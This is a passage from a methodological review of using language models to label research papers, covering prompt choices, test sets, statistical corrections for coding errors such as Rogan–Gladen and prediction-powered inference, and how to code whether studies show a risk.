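A researcher who counts papers makes several decisions that these tests help to judge.

Rules for unclear cases, like Silva's instruction to keep doubtful papers, may change the percentage. In the test with peer reviews, one prompt described AI detection as promising and added rules for weighing unclear evidence. Five successive GPT models labelled 3% to 8% of the reviews as AI-written with this prompt, compared with 0% to 2% with the plain one. Because the prompt changed both the framing and the rules, the rules may not have caused the difference.

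Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of using a tie-break to label ambiguous texts. The lower bound counts none of the ambiguous texts as having the label, and the upper bound counts all of them. If 60 of 1,000 papers are clearly about safety and another 25 could reasonably go either way, the share is between 6.0% and 8.5%. To find the ambiguous papers, people judge only a random subset, and disagreement among several models serves as a rough indicator for the rest. The bounds assume that the labels on the clear papers are right.

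Many prompts ask the model to justify its label, and the position of the justification can matter. Silva had the model first copy the phrase that shows how an abstract treats race, then choose the label for race. Roytburg and Miller asked for a one-sentence reason at the end of the answer. A model writes its answer from beginning to end, so a reason that follows the label can't affect the label unless the model has already reasoned privately. Neither study compared the two orders. Copying a phrase also lets a person check it against the abstract in seconds.

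Asking for evidence for only one answer is riskier. When the prompt told models to consider evidence that a review might be AI-written, the rates for two Grok models rose from 1% to 5% and 6%, while no Claude model's rate changed. A prompt for coding safety papers should therefore ask for the phrase that best shows the paper's main aim, rather than for signs that the paper is about safety.

Putting several papers in one prompt saves money, because the model reads the codebook only once. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) argues for doing this. But it can also change the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the 2020 reviews as AI-written when each prompt held one review, and 11% to 13% when each held ten. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0% to between 3% and 6%, and the GPT models hardly changed.

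Roytburg and Miller processed papers in batches of eight, each batch from a single conference. Their published prompt covers only one paper, so they may have sent eight separate requests at once. If the eight papers shared a prompt, a paper's label may have depended on the other seven. Coding a few hundred papers both one per prompt and eight per prompt would show whether sharing a prompt changes the percentage.

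Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, made less difference. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased Grok 4.20's figure from 0% to 6% and GPT-5.1's from 2% to 4%, but the figures for the other models with valid results changed by at most one percentage point. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

Version changes are harder to notice. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that companies may change a cloud model without telling users and may withdraw older versions. According to *OLAF* (2025), which proposes a framework for labelling data in software engineering research, published studies sometimes omit the prompt, the model version or the settings, all of which others need to repeat the count.

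A version change can create a false trend even when everyone knows about it. With ten reviews per prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 1% of the reviews as AI-written, and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, labelled 11% to 13%. Someone who coded one year's papers with the first and the next year's with the second could report a tenfold increase caused only by the switch. Silva used one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for screening and another for detailed coding, and named both. Both stages covered all the years, so the switch can't have created Silva's trend. Models that researchers download and run themselves don't change unless the researchers replace them.

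### Testing the prompt on other papers

Revising a prompt until it works well on a set of hand-coded papers makes its accuracy on those papers higher than its accuracy on new ones, so researchers need to test the final version on other hand-coded papers.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies how language-processing papers report human evaluations of generated text. Five people coded 284 papers by hand, using a codebook of 37 questions. The team refined the prompts on 26 of these papers, all coded by the two lead authors, and tested the final prompts on 125 others, 25 from each of the five coders. The human labels were the study's main evidence, but the team also had the model code the papers they couldn't read, and reported its results only for questions on which its accuracy in the test was above 0.75.

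The test set is large enough to find questions that the model handles badly, but with 125 papers, a measured accuracy of 0.75 could easily mean a true accuracy of 0.70 or 0.80. The accuracy cutoff works poorly for rare practices. Only 9% of the hand-coded papers reported statistical metrics, so a model that always answered "no" would easily pass on that question. Reporting sensitivity and specificity for each question would reveal this problem.

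A cutoff much higher than 0.75 might not have been realistic. After training, the contributing coders agreed with the lead authors on 81% of the yes-or-no questions, so the test set labels probably contain mistakes. A larger problem is that Mei and colleagues hand-coded only papers from 2024 and 2025, while the model also coded papers from 2023. A test sample should cover every year of the trend, because a prompt may work less well on papers that use older vocabulary.

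### Reporting a range

A prompt that passes such a test is only one of several that might have passed. Baumann and colleagues recommend running the analysis with every reasonable configuration and publishing all the results, which is called multiverse analysis. A count of papers could use three versions of the prompt with each of three models, which gives nine percentages. The paper would then report, for instance, that the share of safety papers was 6.4% with the main coder and between 5% and 8% across all nine combinations.

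Thomas and colleagues object that researchers can also pick which checks to run and report, so stable results across the chosen checks prove little. They propose committing to a prompt in advance and running it on the next suitable model to be released. Of 23 combinations that had produced a false share of AI-written reviews, 17 no longer did so with the next model. Their objection is much weaker if researchers list the prompts and models before the first run and report every result.

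The models in the list should be good enough to be real alternatives. Adding a weak model widens the range but gives no information about the papers, and Nakamura and colleagues advise dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other. Different model families are better than several versions of one, since related models tend to make similar mistakes. A narrow range doesn't prove that the percentage is right, because all the coders may misread the same rule.

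Running every prompt with every model shows whether variation in a count of papers comes from the prompt or the model. If the percentage changes with the prompt's wording whichever model is used, the codebook is probably ambiguous. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), which compares peer reviews by people and by language models, used a similar design. It had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B both write reviews and code them, in all four pairings, so the researchers could see whether a finding depended on the model that wrote the reviews or the model that coded them.

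Having several models vote on each paper produces a single figure and hides how much the models disagree. Mei and colleagues had three models vote on whether a paper studied long-form text and included human evaluation. People then read 356 of the papers the models had kept and found that 72 (20%) did not qualify.

Silva ran a second model only on samples, which was enough to measure agreement between the models but not to repeat the count for every paper. A full second run would show whether safety still overtook ethics in 2025, when only 69 papers separated them. Researchers should also recalculate the trend in each run, since two models can give similar shares for one year but different growth rates.

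### Replacing the model

Researchers who update a count every year will eventually have to replace the model that produced it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) shows how a team can test replacements. The tracker codes incident reports rather than papers, sorting AI failures and misuse by severity, cause and type of risk. The MIT team compared the model it was using, Claude Sonnet 4, with seven candidates.

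Two people independently coded ten incidents under the tracker's five classification schemes, then agreed on final labels. The team compared each model's labels with these, using the two people's agreement before discussion as the baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 matched or beat the current model on most of the schemes, but no model was best at everything. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the strongest on severity, but across three runs on the same incidents it gave the same answer only 69% of the time on average, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6.

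Every model did much worse than the two people on one scheme, the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, and four of the eight models agreed with the human labels less than chance would predict. The team had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their ratings and suggest five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on every scheme.

That success is weak evidence, because the team measured the improvement on the same ten incidents they used to develop the clarifications. On three of the schemes, including the risk levels, one incident changes the share of matching labels by ten percentage points. The baseline is also easier to reach than it sounds, because MIT compared the models with the labels that people had settled on together. Two people who each make some mistakes will usually agree with each other less than either agrees with those settled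 labels. The team acknowledges that the sample is small and plans a larger study, with some incidents held back for testing.

They also plan to recode the whole database with the new model and prompt. Otherwise, different coders would have labeled the older and newer incidents, and any change in the types of incident could come from the switch.

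## Correcting a percentage for coding errors

Coding the papers with several prompts and models shows how much a percentage depends on the prompt and model used, but the results may all be wrong in the same direction. If people code a random sample of the papers (an audit sample), researchers can estimate how often the model errs and what the percentage would be without those errors.

### From the true share to the reported one and back

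Suppose 5% of papers should have a certain label, and a model codes them with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Of every 10,000 papers, 500 should have the label, and the model finds 450 of them. The other 9,500 should not, but the model wrongly labels 5% of those, or 475. It therefore labels 925 papers, and the researchers report 9.25%. Although the model codes 94.75% of the papers correctly, more than half of the papers it labels should not have the label.

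Write p for the true share, q for the reported share, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Then

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term is the share of papers that the model labels correctly, and the second is the share that it labels by mistake. Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, it gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 5%.

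Much of the recent work on this correction comes from people who use language models as judges of other models' answers. The mathematics is the same, with correct answers in place of labelled papers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two kinds of mistake cancel when the true share is (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), which is one third for the coder in the example. The reported share is too high when the true share is below this value and too low when it is above.

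The correction makes little difference when the true share is near the point where false positives and false negatives cancel. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) searched for security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions that people add to AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills, and the corrected share was 26.5%. The correction was small partly because the classifier had a specificity of 94.2%, and partly by luck, because its errors cancel at a true share of 25%. If only 2% of the skills had flaws, the same classifier would flag more than 7%.

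### When the error rates are only estimates

The formula recovers exactly 5% only because the example uses the true error rates. If the researchers estimated the specificity at 0.97, they would get 7.2%, and at 0.93 they would get 2.7%. Mistakes about sensitivity matter much less here because sensitivity applies to only the 500 papers with the label, while specificity applies to the other 9,500. A sensitivity estimate of 0.85 would give 5.3%, and 0.95 would give 4.7%.

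To estimate the specificity to within two percentage points, people would have to code about 460 papers that truly lack the label. Few of the studies in earlier sections had test sets that large.

People should also choose the papers they code at random from the same collection that the model codes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which covers the similar problem of estimating how much content on a platform breaks the rules, warns that error rates from a convenient test set can make the correction wrong, because the model may make more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others. A test set of typical safety papers and obviously unrelated ones would make almost any model look accurate, because it leaves out the borderline papers where most mistakes happen.

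### What coding errors do to a trend

With the same coder, a true share of 1% appears as 5.9% and a true share of 6% as 10.1%, so a sixfold increase in the true share raises the reported share by a factor of only 1.7.

Coding errors distort the rise in percentage points less, shrinking it only from 5 to about 4.3. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the general rule. If the error rates are the same in both groups, subtracting one share from the other cancels the false positives and leaves the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.85 here.

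Even a very low false positive rate can distort a multiple when the first year's share is tiny. Silva found 34 safety papers among the 6,946 accepted in 2020. A false positive rate of 0.5% would produce about 35, so the actual rate must be lower if any of the 34 are real safety papers. If it were 0.2% in every year, the true share would have grown about 21-fold between 2020 and 2025, not 13-fold. Sensitivity doesn't affect this multiple if it is the same in both years, because it scales both shares equally.

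### Rare labels

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, coded company annual reports instead of papers, but their study shows what happens to rare labels. They extracted 24,189 passages that mention AI from 9,821 reports by UK-listed companies. Gemini 3 Flash then labelled each passage for topics such as the company's use of AI, risks from AI, and harm, meaning a past incident that AI caused.

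One person labelled 474 passages to test the model. The model had tagged 40 of them as harm, but none of the 474 described a real incident, so all 40 tags were wrong and the test couldn't measure sensitivity. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires both sensitivity and specificity, so it couldn't be used for this label.

Jaworski and Sutton instead read every passage tagged as harm in the full collection. There were only nine, and five of them described real incidents.

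The model wrongly tagged 8.4% of the test passages. At that rate it would have tagged about 2,000 of the 24,189 in the full run, but it tagged far fewer. It must have applied the label much more strictly in the full run, perhaps because the prompt or a threshold had changed. Using the test's error rate to correct the full count would give a negative share, so researchers need to measure error rates on the labels they publish.

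The same question applies to Silva's rarest categories. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 14 have scheming and deception as their main topic, 11 have dangerous-capability evaluations, 2 have control and 1 has biorisk. If the model wrongly put 0.64% of the other safety papers under scheming, those errors would account for all 14. Even if people coded 400 random safety papers on other topics and found no false positives, they couldn't rule out that error rate at the usual 95% level, which would take about 470 papers. Silva's comparison with a second model included 100 randomly chosen safety papers, and a sample of that size would more likely than not contain no scheming papers.

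Anyone can read the 14 abstracts in an hour and remove the false positives, as Jaworski and Sutton did with their nine passages. Finding the papers the model missed is much harder. If one in 200 of the other safety papers were about scheming, there would be 11 more, and a random sample of 200 would contain only one of them on average. A researcher could instead have a model reread all 2,182 abstracts with a prompt only about scheming, then check every paper it finds. Some of the papers this adds would not be errors in the first count, because Silva gave each paper one main topic, and a study that uses interpretability to detect scheming could reasonably go under either.

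*Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a language model that checks the conversations of AI agents handling transactions. In one test the model reported a defect rate of zero, although it generally caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defects. The paper concludes that, without human data, such a result puts no limit on the true rate.

That is correct if the sensitivity is unknown, but we can calculate a limit once it has been measured. Silva found that none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities and gave an upper limit of 0.18%, which assumes the model misses nothing. If the model finds 90% of such papers, the limit is 0.2%, and if it finds 20%, the limit is 0.9%.

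### Confidence intervals that include coding errors

The usual confidence interval for a percentage shows how much the percentage could vary by chance from one sample of papers to another, assuming the labels are correct. With 69,290 papers, as in Silva's corpus, the interval around 9.25% would be about 9.0% to 9.5%, which is far from the true share of 5%.

The same could be true of Silva's 11.3% of safety papers that mention harm to people. Nobody has measured the model's sensitivity and specificity on this label, but if they were 0.90 and 0.97, the corrected share would be 9.5%, below Silva's interval of 10.0% to 12.7%.

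Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes the uncertainty about the model's error rates. Apart from small adjustments, it uses this variance:

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of papers the model coded, m₀ is the number of human-coded papers without the label, and m₁ is the number with it. The three terms in the square brackets represent uncertainty about the reported share, the specificity and the sensitivity. Suppose people code 400 random papers, 20 with the label and 380 without. The corrected share is then 5% plus or minus 2.6 percentage points. About 90% of the variance comes from the specificity and only 1% from the reported share, so having the model code more papers would hardly narrow this range.

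In their simulations, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The usual confidence interval almost never contained the true share, except near the point where false positives and false negatives cancel. The corrected interval contained the true share about 95% of the time.

Researchers can also get such an interval by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points. Measured against human labels for 164 pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The team resampled whole reviewed papers, because pairs from the same paper are related. They did this 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity and applying the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. The team acknowledges that the method assumes the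 same sensitivity and specificity for all 65,704 pairs. The specificity estimate is also based on only three mistakes in 94 pairs.

People who code 400 papers could also ignore the model and report their own percentage, which would be 5% plus or minus 2.1 points, a narrower interval than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues give a formula for when the correction is worth using instead. By this formula, the model needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.96 for a label that 5% of papers have, and about 0.99 for a label that 1% have. On one benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough.

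### Combining human and model labels

The model's labels still contain useful information, and other methods make better use of them.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, build on a method from survey sampling called the difference estimator. For a share, it is

corrected share = model's share in the whole corpus − (model's share in the audit sample − human share in the audit sample)

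Researchers measure how much the model overcounts in the audit sample and subtract that from its result for the corpus. If the model labels 37 of the 400 audited papers as positive and people label 20, the model overcounts by 17 papers, or 4.25 percentage points. Subtracting this from the model's corpus result of 9.25% leaves 5%. This method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

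The width of the interval depends mainly on how often the model and the human coders disagree. In this example it is 2.2 points either way, slightly wider than with the human labels alone. With the basic estimator, poor predictions can make the result less precise, although *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes them as merely failing to make it more precise.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the model's labels a weight, λ:

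corrected share = human share in the audit sample + λ × (model's share in the whole corpus − model's share in the audit sample)

Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the difference estimator. The best value depends on the data, and in the example it is about 0.48 because roughly half of the model's positive labels are wrong. Using this value narrows the interval to 1.6 percentage points either way. Without a model, people would have to code about 670 papers to get an interval that narrow.

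| Method, with 69,290 papers and a true share of 5% | Human-coded papers | Estimate on average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 0 | 9.25% | ± 0.2 points |
| Human labels only | 400 | 5% | ± 2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 400 | 5% | ± 2.6 |
| Difference estimator | 400 | 5% | ± 2.2 |
| Weighted version, PPI++ | 400 | 5% | ± 1.6 |

The order of the last three rows holds beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that with large samples the difference estimator has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that for yes-or-no labels no method does better than PPI++ with the best λ.

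Their proof assumes people coded a random sample. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it doesn't need the audit sample to have the same share of labelled papers as the corpus. Suppose researchers chose the 400 papers so that half had the label. The model would label 47.5% of them, which looks like an undercount of 2.5 points, so the difference estimator would raise the share from 9.25% to 11.75%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 5%, because it measures the error rates separately for papers with and without the label. It is therefore better for a ready-made test set with an unusual mix. Someone counting conference papers has the full list and can draw a random sample from it, so PPI++ is usually better there.

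All of these methods also assume that nobody used the audit sample to develop the prompt. Otherwise the model will appear to overcount less than it does in the rest of the corpus, and the correction will be too small.

More accurate labels narrow the interval further. *Model Diversity Over Model Size* (Soria, 2026) found that models tend to assign too many categories to survey answers, and that counting a category only when several models agree removes many false positives. Three cheaper models from different companies did better than GPT-5, but running one model at different temperatures didn't help.

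If three coders like the one in the example made unrelated mistakes, requiring all three to agree would raise specificity to nearly 1 but lower sensitivity to 0.73. The reported share would be 3.7%, which would still need correcting, but the difference estimator's interval would shrink from 2.2 points to about 1.1. Real models share some of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

### Choosing which papers people code

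A random sample is inefficient for rare labels, because most of the papers in it don't have the label. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose design-based supervised learning, which lets researchers choose some papers more often than others. It replaces each paper's label with a corrected value:

corrected value = predicted label + (R / π) × (human label − predicted label)

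R is 1 if people coded the paper and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that the paper was chosen for human coding. A paper that nobody coded keeps its predicted label. For a paper that people coded, the formula multiplies the model's mistake by 1/π so that it also represents similar papers that nobody checked. If every paper had a 1% chance of selection, each mistake found would count as 100 mistakes.

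The average of these values estimates the true share. The predicted label can be the language model's own label. Egami and colleagues instead train a second model on the human-coded papers to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information. They divide the corpus into parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained only on the other parts. When every paper is equally likely to be selected for human coding and the predicted label is the language model's own, the method reduces to the difference estimator.

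In the example, the model labels about 6,409 of the 69,290 papers. Suppose that people code 200 of these and 200 of the other 62,881. Each paper in the first sample then represents about 32 papers, and each in the second about 314. If people find that 103 of the 200 labelled papers should not have the label and that one of the 200 unlabelled papers should, the researchers subtract about 3,300 papers and add 314. This leaves about 3,420 papers, or 4.9% of the total.

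With the same 400 human-coded papers, the interval is now about 1.1 points either way, compared with 1.6 for PPI++ on a random sample. This interval is rough because the result depends heavily on the few missed papers that the human coders found. The estimate would be 4.5% if they had found none and 5.4% if they had found two.

The method requires every paper to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Silva's human check doesn't meet this requirement because it covered only papers on which two models disagreed.

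Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. For 17 of them, they estimated how common each category was, using 100 human labels and labels from a language model that is now old. On a misinformation task, the model was 77.6% accurate. The uncorrected share was off by 9 points, and its 95% interval contained the true share less than 1% of the time. The corrected interval contained it 96% of the time, and the corrected share had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On some other tasks, the model was so inaccurate that using it hardly improved on the human labels alone.

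Estimates from the uncorrected labels were occasionally closer to the truth. On an emotion task, their typical error was 2.9 points, versus 3.2 after correction, although their interval contained the true share only 67% of the time. Corrections remove bias and make the interval's stated coverage accurate, but they add random error. This is also why Baumann and colleagues found that corrected analyses miss more real differences.

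Egami and colleagues also warn that the human labels must be correct and that the whole corpus must be available when people choose which papers to label by hand. An audit of papers up to 2025 therefore can't correct a count of papers from 2026.

### Errors that differ by group or year

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the error rates are the same for all papers. If the rates differ between groups of papers, correcting with the overall rates can give the right percentage for the corpus but the wrong one for every group.

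*High Agreement, Different Stories* (Soria, 2026) compared eight language models with human coders on 3,200 open-ended answers from a survey of people's social networks. The models agreed with the human consensus on 82% to 97% of the decisions in each category, but assigned 67% more categories per answer than the human coders did. Both figures can be true. If a category applies to 15% of answers and a model wrongly adds it to another 10%, the model is right on 90% of answers, but its estimate of the category's share is 25%, which is 67% too high.

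The models agreed less with people on answers from some demographic groups than on answers from others. Differences in the answers' length, clarity and typicality explained part of this. The best models showed a demographic pattern in the same direction as the human labels about 80% of the time. The models reproduced the overall ranking of categories better, with a correlation of 0.75 with the human ranking.

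In a count of papers, the groups might be conferences, countries or years. Suppose the true share of safety papers falls from 6% to 5%, while the model's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93 because more unrelated papers mention safety in passing. The reported share rises from 10.1% to 11.2%. If the researchers apply the first year's error rates to both years, the corrected share rises from 6% to 7.2%. The correction enlarges the false rise because it divides every difference by Se + Sp − 1, which is less than 1.

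*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real data that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. Two judges graded exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the biology questions, Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's with one judge, and 0.18 and 0.53 with the other. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could make the model that was really ahead appear clearly behind. In simulations, this correction could also be less accurate than not correcting at all.

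Fiedler recommends reporting Se + Sp − 1 for each group and the difference between groups. When the value is low, corrected estimates from any method call for caution. Small samples give wide confidence intervals, so an interval for the difference that includes zero doesn't prove that the groups have the same error rates.

Error rates can also change with the amount of text. Jaworski and Sutton counted a report as mentioning AI risk if the model tagged at least one passage in it. Their test's precision and recall imply that the model wrongly tags about 6% of the passages that don't mention a risk. If the errors are independent, a report with two such passages has a 12% chance of at least one false tag, and a report with ten has a 46% chance. Companies now write about AI much more than they did in 2020, so some of the reported rise, from 2.8% to 41.2% of reports, may come from longer discussions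 of AI. Longer papers can also get more false tags when a model codes them one section at a time. If the published percentage counts papers, people therefore need to check whole papers.

Researchers can fix this by having people code a random sample from each group or year and correcting each percentage separately. With design-based supervised learning, they can instead regress the corrected values on the year, because these values are right on average in every year even if the model's errors change.

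Human coding then becomes the main cost. If people code 400 papers from each of two years and the share is near 5%, the estimated difference between the years is uncertain by about 2.3 points either way, even with PPI++. That would be enough to confirm that safety's share of papers rose by about six points between 2020 and 2025, but not that safety overtook ethics in 2025, when only 69 papers, or 0.3% of that year's total, separated them. People would probably have to code thousands of papers to settle that.

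## Coding whether a study shows a risk or a flaw

Findings are harder to code than topics because the coder has to weigh results that may be spread over several tables and differ between tests. One study in Omar and colleagues' review of medical language models found no significant racial bias in GPT-4's diagnoses, but found that the model recommended urgent care more often to older people. Whether that study "found bias" depends on which result the coder considers.

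Human reviewers also have trouble with such cases. Omar and colleagues report that 10 of 11 studies observed racial or ethnic bias, but their discussion describes four of the 11 as finding little or no racial bias, which leaves seven, or 64%. One of those four found little bias in the model itself but unequal outcomes in the patient records it processed, so a coder could reasonably count it either way.

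### Four meanings of "shows a risk"

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI assistant shared by several people reveals one person's messages to another. Their papers could report four kinds of result.

| Code | What the authors did | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | Argued that a shared assistant could leak messages | Some researchers find the risk plausible |
| Shown to occur | Got an assistant to leak a message | A leak can happen under those conditions |
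| Measured | Ran 400 conversations and saw 12 leaks | The rate is about 3% in conversations like these |
| Not found | Ran 400 conversations and saw no leaks | The rate is probably below 1% in conversations like these |

A codebook with the single label "shows a privacy risk" would group the first three papers together. It would also group the fourth with all the papers that include no test for leaks, even though the third and fourth involved the same work.

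*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that are designed for one user but end up involving other people, such as relatives on a shared account. The review identified 118 risk instances, each a traceable case in which involving another person led to an identifiable risk. It coded 94 of these (80%) as empirical, meaning that the study itself produced evidence for the risk, and 24 (20%) as conceptual, meaning that the study only argued for it.

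The "empirical" code still covers very different evidence. One study shows that information can cross between users by describing two people who ran the same application in separate sessions, with a shared cache that did not distinguish between them. Another measures how much information crosses, and found that models leaked more in group conversations than in one-to-one conversations. Interviews also count as evidence, so the reviewers could code a user's worry about a leak as empirical. The 80% is a share of instances, not studies, and one study contributed eight instances.

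The review has no code for a risk that researchers looked for and did not find, and it included only studies with a supported risk. Of the papers that the reviewers found in databases and read in full, 113 covered the right kind of assistant and involved other people. The reviewers excluded 65 of these because they contained no adequately supported risk. Some of the 65 only proposed a new method, but any study that tested for a risk and found nothing would have been among them. This is a sensible way to map known risks, but it means that "all 58 studies found a risk" would be true no matter how many other studies looked for one and found nothing.

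### A flawed dataset and 179 papers

Reviewers also code whether a known flaw affects a paper, which requires even more judgement. For example, researchers use BigCloneBench, a large collection of pairs of Java methods (small units of code), to train and test programs that detect clones, or pieces of code that do the same thing. In *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) found that most of the labelled clones they checked were not clones. The dataset's creators had judges mark which methods contained a certain function, such as copying a file, and then automatically paired methods with the same mark, even if that function was a minor part of both. In the largest subset, where the paired methods have little text in common, they estimate that 93.9% of the pairs are wrong.

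They next asked how many published papers made claims that this flaw could weaken. After removing surveys and papers that did not use the dataset, they had 179 papers to classify. GPT-4o read each paper and answered factual questions about it, with supporting quotations. They then told the model that about 93% of the pairs were not clones, and asked whether this would "weaken or invalidate" any claims in the paper. One of the two researchers checked every paper while looking at the model's labels and evidence, and the other classified the papers without seeing these. The two then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels.

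| Coder | Papers labelled as affected | Share of 179 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 174 | 97.2% |
| Researcher who saw the model's labels | 137 | 76.5% |
| Researcher who did not | 125 | 69.8% |
| Final human consensus | 128 | 71.5% |

The model agreed with the consensus on 73.2% of papers, but always answering "affected" would have matched it on 71.5%. The published figures imply that the model identified 127 of the 128 affected papers (99% sensitivity) but only 4 of the 51 unaffected ones (8% specificity). A statistical correction would help little, because small errors in the estimated specificity would change the result substantially. With the Rogan–Gladen formula, overestimating the specificity by two percentage points would raise the corrected share of affected papers from 72% to 78%.

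The wording of the prompt probably contributed. Almost every paper has some claim that bad data could weaken, and the prompt did not describe what an unaffected paper would look like. In another part of the study, the same version of GPT-4o answered a neutral question about whether 406 pairs of methods were functionally similar, without seeing the dataset's labels. It agreed with the researchers on 97% of the pairs, with a kappa of about 0.73, compared with 0.10 for the papers. The two tasks differ, so the wording can't explain the whole gap. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul used it to extract information and make a first pass, and people decided every label.

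The researcher who saw the model's labels agreed with them 77.5% of the time, and the other 71.5%. When the two discussed their 23 disagreements, they settled 16 in favor of the researcher who had not seen the labels. Eleven cases involved papers whose programs had found few of the supposed clones in the flawed subset. The model and the first researcher had marked these papers as affected. The second researcher argued that a program with a low score had not learned the wrong labels, and the first agreed.

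Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul note that this pattern would fit anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But the two people might have disagreed in the same way without the model. A better test would have each person code half of the papers with the model's labels and half without. The final count also depends on how the two people resolved the argument about low scores. If they had decided those eleven papers the other way, the consensus would have been 139 papers, or 78%.

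### Printed facts and judgements

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) measured how much less coders agree on judgements than on facts. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks). For each paper, the survey recorded whether the researchers had measured agreement between their raters with a statistic that corrects for chance, and whether that statistic suited the way they had collected the ratings. Caban and three models from different companies (Nemotron, Gemma and Qwen) each coded all the papers. The models read the full texts without seeing Caban's codes.

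| What the four coders recorded | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Which chance-corrected statistic the authors computed, if any | 0.834 |
| What kind of scale the ratings used | 0.525 |
| How the raters were assigned to items | 0.371 |
| Whether the statistic was used correctly | 0.549 |

A coder can answer the first question by looking for the statistic in the paper. Caban found none in 26 of the 55 papers (47%). To answer the last question, a coder has to work out the rating design from a description that may be incomplete, then compare it with the statistic's assumptions. Caban judged that 80% of the papers had an unsuitable, incompletely reported or missing statistic. Across the four coders, the figure ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%.

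Some of the disagreement came from a broken rule. When a coder found no statistic in a paper, the codebook required the final judgement to record the statistic as missing. Qwen failed to do this in 36 of 127 cases. A program could have applied the rule without error. Repeating the run did little to identify a weak coder. Qwen gave the same answer to the first question in 98% of repeated runs, but it agreed with Caban less than the other two models did.

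The models also had to quote the passage supporting each answer, and Caban used a program to search the papers for these quotations. Between 8% and 10% were missing. An answer with an invented quotation may still be right, but a reader can't check it.

The 80% would not describe the field even if all four coders had agreed on it, because Caban chose the papers to cover the main ways of going wrong, and some of the selection categories were defined by misuse. Caban acknowledges this and bases the argument mainly on the 26 papers without a statistic.

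Researchers can reduce this problem by replacing one large judgement with several questions about facts stated in the paper. A codebook on deception, for instance, could record whether the authors ran a test, how many trials they ran, and in how many of them the model deceived someone, with a quotation for each. A program could then sort the papers into asserted, shown to occur, measured and not found. People would still have to judge whether the test measures deception, and they can report that judgement separately, with the range across coders.

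### How strongly authors commit themselves

Some judgements are hard to break into parts. Whether authors present a risk as established or only possible depends on hedging and context, and they may never state their position outright. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026) tested language models on a similar problem in Bayesian cognitive science, which describes perception and thought as reasoning with probabilities. Some researchers believe that the brain really performs these calculations, others treat them as useful mathematics, and many don't explicitly take a side.

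One expert scored 251 passages from 15 articles on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean a stronger belief that the brain performs the calculations. The scale was divided into seven bands. The team developed a prompt on some of these passages and tested it on others. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro then used the prompt to score 6,858 passages from 210 articles. Agreement among the models was 0.80 for the scores (intraclass correlation) and 0.76 for the bands (alpha).

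On the 859 passages in the three middle bands, which include the most hedged ones, these figures fell to 0.14 and 0.16. They fell partly because both statistics compare the coders' disagreement with the spread of the scores, and the middle bands cover only part of the scale. The two most common bands are far apart, which helps explain why agreement on them was 0.83 and 0.78. Still, a coder that can separate only the clear cases would be little help in deciding whether authors who write "may" are warning of a real danger.

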